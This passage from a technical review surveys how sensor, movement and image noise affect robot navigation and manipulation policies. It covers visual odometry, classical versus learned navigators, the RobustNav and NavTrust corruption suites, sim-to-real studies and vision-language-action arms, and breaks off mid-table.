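The movement errors came from tests of LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot with an arm. Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020) also took similar measurements for *Learning to Explore Using Active Neural SLAM*. They commanded a LoCoBot to drive forward 25 cm or turn 10 degrees left or right. Action noise was the difference between the commanded movement and where the robot ended up. Observation noise was the difference between where it ended up and its motion sensors' estimate. They fitted a separate statistical model to each kind of error for each movement, using 600 measurements per model.

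The errors look small. In the LoCoBot model used by Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, a forward step also turns the robot by 0.008 radians on average, or about half a degree. Suppose the robot tracks its position only by counting its own commands, and every step has exactly this average error. After $n$ steps its heading is wrong by $0.008n$ radians, and each 25 cm step carries it sideways in proportion. The total sideways error in metres is about

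$$0.25 \times 0.008 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 0.001\, n(n+1).$$

After 19 steps, or less than 5 m, the error is 38 cm, which exceeds the 36 cm allowance. After 40 steps it is 1.6 m. A robot could correct for a known average error, but random errors and collisions would remain. When Datta and colleagues tested this kind of command counting, known as dead reckoning, it reached the goal in 31% of episodes with collisions as the only source of error, and in 2% with LoCoBot noise.

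Policies trained on the original task rarely succeeded in the realistic one. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) report a success rate of about 5% in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* Zhao and colleagues give 0.3%, the score of the Habitat team's entry on the challenge leaderboard.

The missing position sensor caused most of the fall in success. When Datta and colleagues removed only that sensor, leaving the images clean and the movement exact, success dropped from 95% to 10%. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal. Partsey and colleagues kept the depth images and movement noisy but gave the policy its true position, and it succeeded in 99.8% of episodes. Their policy had trained with this noise, so the result shows that a policy can learn to handle it, but doesn't show how well a policy would do without that training.

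The robots without a position sensor mostly got near the goal and then stopped in the wrong place. Datta and colleagues introduced a score called SoftSPL to detect this. It replaces the success-or-failure term in SPL with the fraction of the starting distance to the goal that the robot covered. Removing the position sensor cut SPL from 0.87 to 0.10 but SoftSPL only from 0.87 to 0.73.

### How visual odometry works

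Visual odometry estimates a robot's movement by comparing successive camera images. Datta and colleagues added it to a point-goal policy, and the later systems of Zhao and Partsey use the same loop:

1. The robot carries out an action and takes a new image.
2. A network compares the new image with the previous one and estimates how far the robot moved and turned.
3. A fixed calculation uses this estimate to update the goal's coordinates relative to the robot.
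4. The navigation policy receives the updated coordinates and the new depth image, and chooses the next action.

For step 3, suppose the goal is $x$ metres ahead of the robot and $y$ metres to its left. If the robot moves $a$ metres forward and $b$ metres to the left, then turns left by an angle $\theta$, the new coordinates are

$$x' = (x-a)\cos\theta + (y-b)\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -(x-a)\sin\theta + (y-b)\cos\theta.$$

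For example, if the goal is 5 m straight ahead and the robot turns left by 30 degrees, the goal is then 4.33 m ahead and 2.50 m to the right. If the network estimates the turn as 28 degrees, the calculation puts the goal 4.41 m ahead and 2.35 m to the right. This single two-degree error puts the estimated goal 17 cm from its true position, which is almost half the allowance.

Each position update starts from the previous estimate, so an error persists for the rest of the episode. Successive errors are therefore strongly correlated, and averaging the estimates does little to remove them. These errors do more harm on longer routes. Chaplot and colleagues had a robot explore buildings with noisy motion sensors, then removed the network that corrected its position estimate. The share of the building it explored fell by 1 percentage point in small scenes and by 9 points in large ones.

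### Why a separate odometry network helped

A single network with a memory could in principle learn to track its own position. Datta and colleagues also trained some single-network policies to predict either the goal's relative position or the robot's latest movement. With clean images and exact movement, these policies succeeded in 19% and 9% of episodes, compared with 54% for the policy with separate odometry. All of them had access to the true position during training, so the advantage probably comes from step 3, which the separate design computes with exact geometry but a single network has to learn.

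Keeping odometry separate from the policy also saves a lot of training. Zhao and colleagues trained their odometry network on one million pairs of images, while the navigation policy needed over a billion images and about six months of GPU time. They could take a policy trained with exact positions and replace the position sensor with odometry. This scored 69.8% on the challenge, and briefly training the policy further raised the score only to 71.7%.

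That result beat the previous best of 64.5%, set by a system that built a map and planned on it, and took about a sixth of that system's computing time. The winner of the 2020 competition had reached 29%. In tests on other buildings, training a separate odometry network for each action raised success from 68% to 75%. A forward step and a turn produce such different movements that a single network did not learn both well. With all of Zhao and colleagues' improvements, success on these buildings reached 82%, compared with 97% for the same kind of policy given its true position.

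Partsey and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap, mainly with more data. They kept the navigation policy fixed and improved only the odometry. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above, except the last, which replaces odometry with the true position.

| Odometry | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 0.5 million image pairs | 64% | 0.52 |
| Robot's action as an extra input | 72% | 0.58 |
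| Mirrored and reversed image pairs | 77% | 0.62 |
| 1.5 million image pairs | 85% | 0.68 |
| Larger network | 88% | 0.71 |
| 5 million image pairs | 96% | 0.77 |
| True position | 99.8% | 0.80 |

Mirroring and reversing the image pairs provides more training data without collecting new images. A mirrored image shows a plausible house with the opposite layout, and a left turn seen in reverse is a right turn. Partsey and colleagues also used the mirrored and reversed pairs during navigation, averaging the network's estimates over them.

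On the hidden test buildings of the 2021 challenge, the full system scored 94% success and an SPL of 0.74. Even a perfect navigator would not reach an SPL of 1, because noisy movement pushes the robot off the shortest path. On the buildings in the table, a planner that had the true map scored only about 0.84, so the learned system's 0.77 is closer to the practical limit than a comparison with 1 suggests.

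Partsey and colleagues conclude that estimating position is the only bottleneck. Image noise may still hurt performance, since the odometry network works from the same noisy images. The odometry also transferred poorly to a different collection of scanned buildings, where success with odometry fell from 96% to 79%, compared with a drop from 99.8% to 94% with the true position.

On a real LoCoBot, with no further training, the system succeeded in one of nine episodes. It covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average but mostly failed to stop within the allowed distance of the goal, like the simulated robots without a position sensor. Nine episodes are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but they show that the 94% success rate in simulation did not carry over to the real robot.

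### Position errors with real photographs

Rosano, Furnari and colleagues (2020), in *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat*, tested a policy on real photographs without running a real robot. They took 24,896 photographs of a 150-square-metre office and matched them to a 3D scan of the same rooms. As the simulated robot moved through the scan, the policy received the nearest photograph taken within about 16 degrees of the robot's heading.

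This robot had a position sensor with random errors, and its movements also had errors. The photographs had no added noise. The medium movement errors match those measured on the robot that took the photographs, and the medium position errors are typical of camera-based indoor positioning. The policy had to stop within 20 cm of the goal. The table gives the standard deviations of the errors and the resulting SPL.

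| Noise level | Position sensor | Movement | SPL, trained without noise | SPL, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact | exact | 0.80 | – |
| Small | 20 cm, 7° | 5 cm, 5° | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 40 cm, 15° | 10 cm, 10° | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Large | 80 cm, 30° | 20 cm, 20° | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Errors typical of real equipment halved the SPL, and training with the same errors lowered it further at every error level. On computer-generated images of the same office, training with noise usually helped. For example, with medium position errors alone, it raised SPL from 0.51 to 0.71.

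Rosano and colleagues suggest that navigating by real photographs is harder, but their training schedule could also explain the result. The policy learned the task on generated images without noise before practising with noise, whereas on photographs it had to adapt to the new images and the noise together. It had 1.2 million steps to do both, the same number that the other policy spent on the images alone. A longer schedule might give a different result. Repeating the training might too, since the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

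In the tests on generated images, medium position errors alone cut SPL from 0.91 to 0.51, while medium movement errors alone cut it only to 0.89. Both error levels reflect real equipment, whereas comparisons of observation and action noise often depend on arbitrary units. A robot with a position sensor can detect a movement error and correct it at the next step, but it has no similar way to check the sensor itself.

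The policy compensated for some of the sensor's errors. If the errors in the two directions are independent, a reading with 40 cm errors falls within 20 cm of the true position only about 12% of the time. The policy still stopped within 20 cm of the goal in 57% of episodes, so it must have used more than its latest reading. It could have used its memory to combine earlier readings, or recognised parts of the office, since it had also trained there.

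### Learned and hand-built navigators

A classical navigator has separate hand-written parts. A localiser estimates the robot's position, a mapper marks obstacles on a grid, a planner finds a path across the grid, and a controller turns the path into movements. Kojima and Deng (2019), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, built such a system and compared it in simulated houses with UNREAL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Both systems received depth images and the correct distance and direction to the goal.

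To test noisy depth, Kojima and Deng replaced the true depth images with estimates that another network made from colour images. The estimates had a typical error of about 0.6 m. The table shows the success rates.

| Navigator | Depth | Two-room houses | Three- to five-room houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | True | 74% | 76% |
| Classical | Estimated | 11% | 1% |
| UNREAL | True | 48% | 18% |
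| UNREAL | Estimated | 41% | 14% |

The classical system did far better than the learned navigator when given true depth, but far worse when depth was estimated. Adding Gaussian noise to the true depth had a similar effect. On a second set of buildings, another learned navigator, CMP, outperformed the classical system by more than 35 percentage points at some noise levels.

The classical system was fragile because each part treats the output of the part before it as correct. The mapper turns every depth pixel into a point in space and classifies it by height as obstacle or free floor. An obstacle point at distance $d$ metres adds $0.5/d$ to the score of its grid cell, up to a maximum of 1. The planner gives a straight move into an empty cell a weight of 1 and adds 2,000 times the cell's score. One false obstacle point 2 m away adds 0.25 to the score, which raises the weight of entering that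 cell from 1 to 501, so the planner will take a detour of hundreds of cells to avoid it.

The mapper can undo the mistake, because each later point it classifies as free floor multiplies the score by 0.9. But it takes 59 such points to bring the extra cost below 1.

Noise also enters through the localiser, which estimates movement by aligning successive sets of depth points. If it gets the position wrong, the mapper puts real obstacles in the wrong cells. The system also treats a forward step that appears to end somewhere unexpected as a collision and marks the intended cell as an obstacle, so a localisation error can add an obstacle where the robot hit nothing. Zhao and colleagues noticed a related problem with the Redwood noise, which is hardly visible in a depth image but produces holes and false blockages once the depth points are projected onto a floor plan.

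UNREAL has no map for noise to corrupt, but part of its robustness seems to come from making little use of the depth images. Even with true depth, about two thirds of its forward moves ended in a collision, compared with 6% for the classical system. It also received the correct direction to the goal at every step, which would have been enough to finish many of the easier episodes.

Datta and colleagues found the opposite ranking when the movement was noisy and the depth images were clean. Their classical system succeeded in 71% of episodes with exact movement and 70% with LoCoBot noise. The success rate of their learned policy with odometry fell from 54% to 2%, and retraining both its parts raised it only to 6%. The classical system took long routes, however, and its SPL fell from 0.48 to 0.27. It also took a random action one time in ten, which helped it get unstuck. Whether classical or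 learned navigators are more fragile therefore depends on whether the noise is in the depth images or the movement. The learned systems in this comparison predate the better odometry of Zhao and Partsey.

### Whether better tuning would have saved the classical system

A robotics engineer could object that Kojima and Deng's rules suit clean depth data, and that nobody would use them unchanged with a noisy camera. For example, the classical system in Datta and colleagues' tests ignored depth readings beyond 4 m and marked a cell as an obstacle only when at least 128 points fell in it, so one false point would have had no effect.

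Banfi, Woo and Campbell (2022), in *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps*, show how much a planner's mapping range can matter. They simulated a depth camera whose errors appear around the edges of objects, begin 3 m from the camera and grow quickly with distance. They ran the same classical planner using depth readings up to either 7 m or 3.5 m away.

Under high noise, the planner with the 7 m range wrongly declared the goal unreachable in 251 of about 640 runs, including 79 of the 80 from one group of starting points. This never happened with the 3.5 m range, but the robot detects dead ends later with that range. In one group of low-noise runs, it travelled 15.4 m on average, compared with 9.4 m with the longer range.

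Tests on a real robot with a stereo camera gave similar results. Over ten runs per setting, the long-range planner declared the goal unreachable five times and the short-range planner once. In runs that reached the goal, the short-range planner travelled 13.5 m on average and the long-range planner 8.7 m.

The objection is at least partly right, and a poor result for one classical system does not show that classical systems are fragile in general. But Banfi and colleagues' camera had no errors within 3 m, so limiting its range fixed the problem almost completely, and they assumed that the robot knew its position reasonably well. Kojima and Deng's Gaussian noise affected pixels at every distance and also disturbed the localiser, so a shorter range would probably have helped their system less.

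Another remedy is to give the planner more information about which parts of the map are uncertain. Banfi and colleagues also tested a planner that computes two possible routes and sends the robot to a spot with a good view of the uncertain cells before choosing between them. It still used the 7 m range but reported the goal as unreachable only twice in the high-noise runs.

In *Learning to plan with uncertain topological maps*, Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to find routes on a map made up of a network of places, with an estimated probability that the robot can travel between each pair. A classical planner uses only the distances and probabilities. The learned planner also uses visual features from images taken at each place, so it can choose a route through a doorway that the map wrongly marks as probably blocked. It outperformed classical shortest-path planning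 on these uncertain maps.

Chaplot and colleagues combined the two approaches differently, using a classical planner to set short-term targets and a learned policy to steer. When the map wrongly showed a carpet as an obstacle, the learned policy could recognise the carpet in the camera image and steer the robot over it.

### A threshold in the noise level

Performance doesn't always decline steadily as noise increases. In *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (2024), Meijer, Pantic and colleagues tested a navigator that builds no map and reacts only to its current distance readings. A hand-written safety layer pushes the robot away from nearby obstacles, while a network suggests a direction that avoids dead ends. They tested one network with memory and one without in a scan of a real home.

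Each distance reading was multiplied by $1 + e$, where $e$ is a normally distributed error drawn anew for every reading. With a standard deviation of 30%, a wall 2 m away typically appears 60 cm too near or too far.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without memory | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 33% |
| Success with memory | 68% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 40% |

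A test that stopped at 30% would have found no effect. The flat part of the curve is plausible because the navigator combines many readings whose independent errors partly cancel. A consistent error, such as a sensor reading 30% short in every direction, would not cancel, so these results are little evidence of how the navigator would perform with a miscalibrated sensor.

Meijer and colleagues do not explain the sudden drop, but false readings of very close obstacles may be the cause. The safety layer reacts most strongly to such obstacles, so the most harmful readings are those that make a distant wall appear to touch the robot. For a reading to shrink to less than a tenth of the true distance, $e$ must be below −0.9. This almost never happens at 20% noise, but it happens to about 0.1% of readings at 30% and 1.2% at 40%. With 1,024 readings per scan, the paper's example, the number of false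 close obstacles per scan rises from about 1 at 30% noise to about 12 at 40%. If this is the cause, discarding isolated close readings should make the drop occur at a higher noise level.

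## Navigation and object search with corrupted camera images

One or two numbers, such as a standard deviation, are often enough to describe depth noise, but colour images can go wrong in many more ways. The lens may be dirty or out of focus, the room may be dark, or the camera may drop frames. Researchers therefore test camera-driven policies with a corruption suite, a fixed list of image faults simulated in software at set severities.

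### How a corruption suite works

Corruption suites for robots mostly borrow from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of every test photograph. *StableVLA* (2026) uses the three most severe levels to test robot arms.

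The levels are not comparable between corruptions. Fog at level 3 may hide an object that a brightness change at level 3 leaves in plain view. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, on the same corruption:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{E_{1,c} + E_{2,c} + \dots + E_{5,c}}{A_{1,c} + A_{2,c} + \dots + A_{5,c}}$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the classifier's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $A_{s,c}$ is AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a later network, has an average ratio of 0.77 over the 15 corruptions. On clean photographs its error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, a ratio of 0.55. ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer errors than AlexNet on both kinds of image, but its relative advantage is smaller on corrupted ones.

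A researcher tests a policy by running each episode twice with the same start and goal, first with clean images and then with a filter that corrupts every new frame. As in any closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what the camera sees next, so the two runs soon produce different views.

### RobustNav

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) built *ROBUSTNAV*, an early suite of this kind for navigation. They trained agents in 60 simulated apartments and tested them in 15 others, with about 1,100 episodes per task. In the point-goal task, the agent had an exact position sensor. In the object-search task, it had no position sensor and had to find an object, such as a television or an apple, and stop within 1 m of it with the object in view. One version of each agent received only colour images, while the other also received depth images, which were never corrupted.

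The table shows success rates under the seven visual corruptions, using level 5 for those that have levels. The agents used ResNet-18 to process their images, and the first column gives that network's accuracy at naming objects in photographs.

| Corruption | Naming objects | Point goal, colour | Point goal, colour and depth | Object search, colour | Object search, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
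| None | 70% | 99% | 99% | 31% | 36% |
| Low light | 36% | 94% | 99% | 11% | 22% |
| Motion blur | 10% | 96% | 99% | 11% | 20% |
| Cracked lens | 58% | 82% | 96% | 7% | 24% |
| Defocus blur | 9% | 76% | 99% | 5% | 19% |
| Speckle noise | 8% | 67% | 99% | 9% | 19% |
| Narrower field of view | 45% | 42% | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| Spatter on the lens | 20% | 34% | 99% | 7% | 21% |

How much a corruption harms image classification is a poor predictor of how much it harms navigation. Motion blur made the network almost useless for classifying objects but lowered the colour-only point-goal agent's success rate by only 3 percentage points. A cracked lens harmed classification least, yet it harmed the point-goal agent more than motion blur did. A point-goal agent only has to find free floor in a direction it already knows, so it doesn't need to identify objects. Object search depends on recognition, and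 every visual corruption cut the colour-only agent's success rate in that task by about two thirds or more.

The near-perfect results with depth are limited evidence that the agent can handle corrupted colour images, because it had clean depth images and its exact position and probably made little use of colour. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested the winner of the 2020 Habitat Challenge, a map-building system with a depth camera. Spatter did not reduce its success rate under noise-free conditions. Under the challenge's own conditions, with noisy depth and no position sensor, spatter cut its success rate from 66% to 42%.

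Severity levels designed for photographs also did not affect policies in even steps. Defocus blur lowered the colour-only point-goal agent's success from 99% to 95% at level 3 and 76% at level 5. Spatter lowered it to 38% at level 3 and 35% at level 5.

RobustNav's four "dynamics" corruptions change what the robot's actions do, so they are not observation noise. Three (a constant error in each movement, a random error and a drift to one side) lowered the colour-only point-goal agent's success rate by at most 6 percentage points. The fourth, which disables turning in one direction, lowered it to 21%.

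With corrupted images, the agents also collided more often and stayed farther from the target. In object search, they often failed to stop when they reached it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the effect of this failure by ending each episode automatically once the target was in range. This raised success by 7 percentage points with clean images and by 14 under defocus blur combined with drift. Without automatic stopping, the agent succeeded in only about 5% of episodes with blur and drift, so it reached the target about four times as often as it stopped there.

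Common remedies gave mixed results for the colour-only point-goal agent. Training on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images raised success with the narrower view from 42% to 72%, but lowered it under spatter from 34% to 24%. Another method adapted the agent to the corrupted images without reward, by training it to predict how far an image had been rotated. This raised success under spatter to 61%, but lowered success on clean images from 99% to 95%. A similar method, which trained the agent to predict the action taken between two images, cut success on clean images to 37%.

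After the agent trained on spattered images for about 166,000 steps with its normal reward, its success rate reached 92%. The spattered images therefore still contained enough information for the task, and most of the original drop in success occurred because the agent was unfamiliar with them.

### What NavTrust corrupts

RobustNav never corrupted the depth images. *NavTrust* does, and it corrupts written instructions as well.

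| Input | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Colour image | Motion blur, low light, low light with sensor noise, spatter, lens flare, defocus, a black disc in the centre of the frame, frames that randomly go black |
| Depth image | Gaussian noise, missing readings, false echoes from corners and glossy surfaces (multipath), coarse rounding (quantization) |
| Instruction | Rewriting in another style, capital letters, masked words, misleading text before the instruction, misleading text in the model's system prompt |

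Severity runs from 0 to 1. The main image tests use only one setting per dataset, either 0.5 or 0.6, so they do not show the severity at which each system starts to fail.

Four of the seven systems (VLFM, L3MVN, WMNav and PSL) search for objects. The other three (ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid) follow written directions such as "go past the sofa and stop at the door". PSL, NaVid and Uni-NaVid use only colour images, and the rest also use depth. VLFM, for example, builds a map from depth and uses a pretrained vision-language model to estimate which edge of the explored area is most likely to lead to the target.

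The headline metric is the Performance Retention Score, which averages retention over all $K$ corruptions in a group:

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0} + \frac{m_2}{m_0} + \dots + \frac{m_K}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_0$ is the clean score and $m_k$ the score under corruption $k$. ETPNav, for instance, has a clean success rate of 65% on R2R, a standard set of written directions. One retrained version scored 42%, 66%, 61% and 52% under the four depth corruptions. The average is 55.25%, so

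$$\text{PRS} = \frac{55.25}{65} = 0.85.$$

Under Gaussian noise, this version kept only 42/65 = 0.65 of the clean success rate, so the average overstates its robustness to that corruption. The average also gives every corruption equal weight, no matter how often it occurs in practice.

### Which corruptions hurt most

Mild colour corruptions, such as defocus, flare and spatter, lowered success by 6 to 7 points on average. Low light with sensor noise affected the colour-only systems most, reducing success by about 29 points for NaVid and 31 for PSL. Randomly blacked-out frames lowered success by 22 to 27 points for the three colour-only systems and by 15 points for ETPNav, but did not lower it for L3MVN.

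NaVid and similar systems also use past images. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested how many bad frames such systems can tolerate by corrupting a growing share of the images stored in the memory of four instruction-following systems. With half of the images corrupted, success was at most 9 points lower than with clean memory, evidently because the clean images made up for most of the lost information. With 90% corrupted, success was 20 to 43 points lower.

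Depth noise could reduce success far more than any corruption of the colour image. Gaussian depth noise cut L3MVN's success from 50% to 2% and VLFM's from 50% to 0%. Under colour corruption, VLFM had the highest retention of all seven systems, at 0.94. A test suite without depth corruptions would therefore have ranked VLFM as the most robust system, even though it fails completely when its depth camera is noisy.

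Some systems that use depth cameras lost little under the same noise. WMNav's success fell from 55% to 49%, and ETPNav's fell from 56% to 53% on RxR, another set of directions. *NavTrust* suggests that WMNav was less affected because it reasons about the colour panorama and uses depth only to locate things. ETPNav predicts its next waypoints from depth alone, and missing readings cut its success from 56% to 37%. Quantization barely affected the object-search systems, but it lowered ETPNav's success on R2R from 65% to 48%.

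Capital letters in the instructions made almost no difference. With half of the words masked, NaVid lost 12 points, Uni-NaVid 21 and ETPNav 28. Rewriting the directions in a formal or professional style did more harm, with losses of 22 to 26 points for NaVid and 37 to 40 for ETPNav, although a person could still have followed the rewritten directions. *NavTrust* attributes ETPNav's larger losses to its smaller language encoder, which had trained on a narrow range of phrasing.

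### Four attempts to reduce the damage

*NavTrust* compares three ways of protecting ETPNav against image corruption, and one way of protecting all three instruction followers against altered text.

- **Data augmentation** adds corrupted images to the training data. The corruption can change with every frame or stay the same for a whole episode.
- **Distillation** uses a network already trained on corrupted images as a teacher. A student network learns to match its actions and internal features.
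- **Adapters** are small added layers that learn to correct the image features while the original network stays fixed.
- **A safeguard language model** rewrites each instruction in a standard form before the robot starts.

The table gives the retention of each version of ETPNav on R2R. All scores use the original system's clean success rate of 65% as the denominator.

| Method | Colour corruptions | Depth corruptions |
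|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, changing every frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, constant within an episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same at higher severity | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

The adapters raised depth retention from 0.62 to 0.89 while training only about 4% of the system's parameters. On colour images they made performance worse, and success was between 14% and 30% under every corruption. *NavTrust* attributes this to a mismatch with the colour encoder. Distillation was the best compromise, but it requires training a teacher first.

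The averages also hide large differences between methods on individual corruptions. With missing depth readings, success was 51% after frame-by-frame augmentation, 25% after constant augmentation and 66% after distillation. The results table has no row for clean images, so it does not show whether any of the methods made ETPNav worse in normal use.

A more basic problem is that ETPNav's augmented training used the same kinds of corruption as the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this for ImageNet-C, as do Chattopadhyay and colleagues for RobustNav, because the test should measure how a system copes with faults it wasn't trained on. A retention of 0.94 is good evidence that ETPNav can learn to handle these eight colour faults, but only weak evidence of how it would handle others.

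A small safeguard model fine-tuned for the job raised retention under instruction changes by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, a larger general model used with prompting alone, raised it by only 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20, respectively. o3 was better at paraphrasing unusual styles but worse at removing misleading text. Either model adds little delay because it runs only once per episode.

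*NavTrust* also includes a trial on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. With clean inputs, ETPNav and Uni-NaVid both reached the goal in 25 steps.

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light with noise | Failed | 50 steps | ETPNav: 42 steps |
| Blacked-out frames | Failed | 52 steps | ETPNav: 46 steps |
| Professional wording | 55 steps | Failed | Uni-NaVid: 33 steps, ETPNav: 49 steps |

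The remedy was augmentation for the images and the safeguard model for the wording. This matches the simulation, where the colour-only system was weaker on corrupted images and ETPNav was weaker on altered text. But the trial has only one step count per condition, so a difference of 6 or 8 steps could easily be chance.

### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real failures

Corruption filters alter a finished image, whereas real darkness changes the scene before the camera records it. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the real effect by dimming the lamps in a simulator. The success rate of NaVid, which uses only colour images, fell from 22% to 10%. Two systems that use depth images changed little. One fell from 19% to 17%, and the other stayed at 22%. These results agree with *NavTrust* on the weakness of colour-only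 systems, though the light was still simulated.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, scored many networks that label every pixel of a street scene, both on the ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3 and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across networks, the correlation between the average score on the synthetic corruptions and the score on the real photographs was 0.76.

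Synthetic corruptions varied from very good to poor as predictors of performance in individual real conditions. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, with a correlation of 0.87. For fog the correlation was only 0.35, and synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better, at 0.68. Brightness changes predicted performance at night with a correlation of 0.27. A suite's average can thus be useful for ranking networks even when its "fog" score predicts performance in real fog poorly. However, these networks only label images, and a high correlation does not mean that synthetic and real conditions reduce performance by the same amount.

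The most informative comparison of policies comes from *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022), in which a wheeled robot looked for objects such as a couch or a potted plant in six real homes it had never seen. The study compared three approaches, with 60 searches each. The classical system built a map, recognised objects with a pretrained detector and always explored the nearest unexplored area. The modular system used the same map and planner, but a learned policy chose where to explore. The end-to-end system was a network that turned images directly into actions.

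| Approach | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

Almost nothing in the simulation suggested this result. With 60 searches, the modular system's lead over the classical one is only six successes, which could be due to chance. The end-to-end system's sharp drop in success is too large to be due to chance.

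Gervet and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference between simulated and real images. When they trained a network to outline objects in simulated images and then tested it on real ones, its precision score fell from 0.45 to 0.10. The modular system avoided the problem because its detector was trained on real photographs and its exploration policy took only the map as input, which looks much the same in simulation and in reality.

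Improving the end-to-end system in simulation seemed to make it worse in reality. Four versions scored 77%, 71%, 61% and 48% on the simulated benchmark, but 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% respectively in one real home, with ten searches each. Ten searches are too few to rank the versions reliably, but selecting the version with the best simulated score would have meant choosing one that never succeeded in the home.

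The causes of failure also differed between the real world and simulation. Five of the modular system's six real failures came from depth camera errors. Noise made a doorway seen at an angle look blocked, and mirrors and television screens produced false readings. In simulation, where depth readings were perfect, most failures came from flaws in the building scans, which made objects hard to recognise and passages too narrow. Tests that corrupted only the colour images would have missed the main cause of the real failures. *NavTrust*'s depth corruptions target the right sensor, but we cannot tell from Gervet and colleagues' study whether they have the right form or severity.

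*Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) found a similar mismatch with a robot that reads signs and takes directions from people. False and missed detections made up 60% of the recorded causes of failure in real buildings and 43% in simulation. Planning and control problems made up 29% in simulation and none in real buildings. One common error in real buildings was mistaking a poster for a sign, which filters that add blur or darkness to images would not reproduce.

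Simulated homes are becoming more realistic. *LIVIN* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 30 lived-in homes with their everyday clutter. They contain 3.7 objects per square metre, more than twice the density of any of the five older collections in the paper's comparison. The added realism should reduce errors caused by bare or badly scanned rooms, but a simulator still needs a realistic model of the sensors.

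Policies trained on simulated images can work in reality, despite the end-to-end result of 2022. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) built a navigation policy around an image encoder pretrained on diverse data. On a real wheeled robot, the version trained in simulation had a success rate 31 points higher than the version trained on real data. They attribute this to the encoder and to the simulator, which lets the policy learn from the consequences of its own actions, as DAgger does.

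The newest real-robot study of object search, *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), found a smaller gap. A four-legged Spot robot succeeded in 45.5% of 66 searches on a university floor, compared with 53.9% for the same method in simulated homes. The standard error of the real figure is about 6 points, so chance could account for much of the gap. The simulation also used only large and medium-sized objects, and on those sizes the real robot succeeded in 25 of 48 searches, or 52%.

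Chua and colleagues got that result after lowering the detector's confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.35. Before that, motion blur and distortion from the real camera's line-by-line shutter had made the detector miss objects as large as wheelie bins. After the change, the team attributed no failure solely to lighting, sensor noise or network delay. But the lower thresholds produced more false detections, and stopping at the wrong object became the most common failure, in 15 of the 36 unsuccessful searches. Another 14 ran out of time.

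In two searches, the depth camera did not detect a glass wall, and the planner planned a route through it. Spot's own collision detection did not react either, so an operator had to stop the robot. Like a constant offset, this kind of error may remain however many readings the camera takes.

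## Robot arms controlled from camera images and written instructions

Robot arms have the same camera faults as mobile robots, and less room for error because the gripper has to close on the object. Many of the newest arms use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. Many VLAs also receive the arm's joint angles and gripper position.

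OpenVLA, a widely tested example with 7 billion parameters, has three main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers called features, a small network called a projector converts the features into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model produces an action made up of seven numbers. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins, and the language model picks a bin as it would pick the next word of a sentence. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs the numbers directly.

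Most recent VLAs plan a short block of actions, called an action chunk, from each set of images. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the arm carries out only the first part of the chunk, then takes new images and plans again. For example, it might plan six actions, carry out three and discard the rest. The arm does not react to new images between plans, so a single bad frame at the moment of planning can spoil several movements.

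### Seven kinds of change

Researchers often test VLA models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tabletop tasks in four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things in these tasks, one at a time, to make 10,030 harder variants. The table shows success rates in per cent for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera.

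| Change | What differs | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
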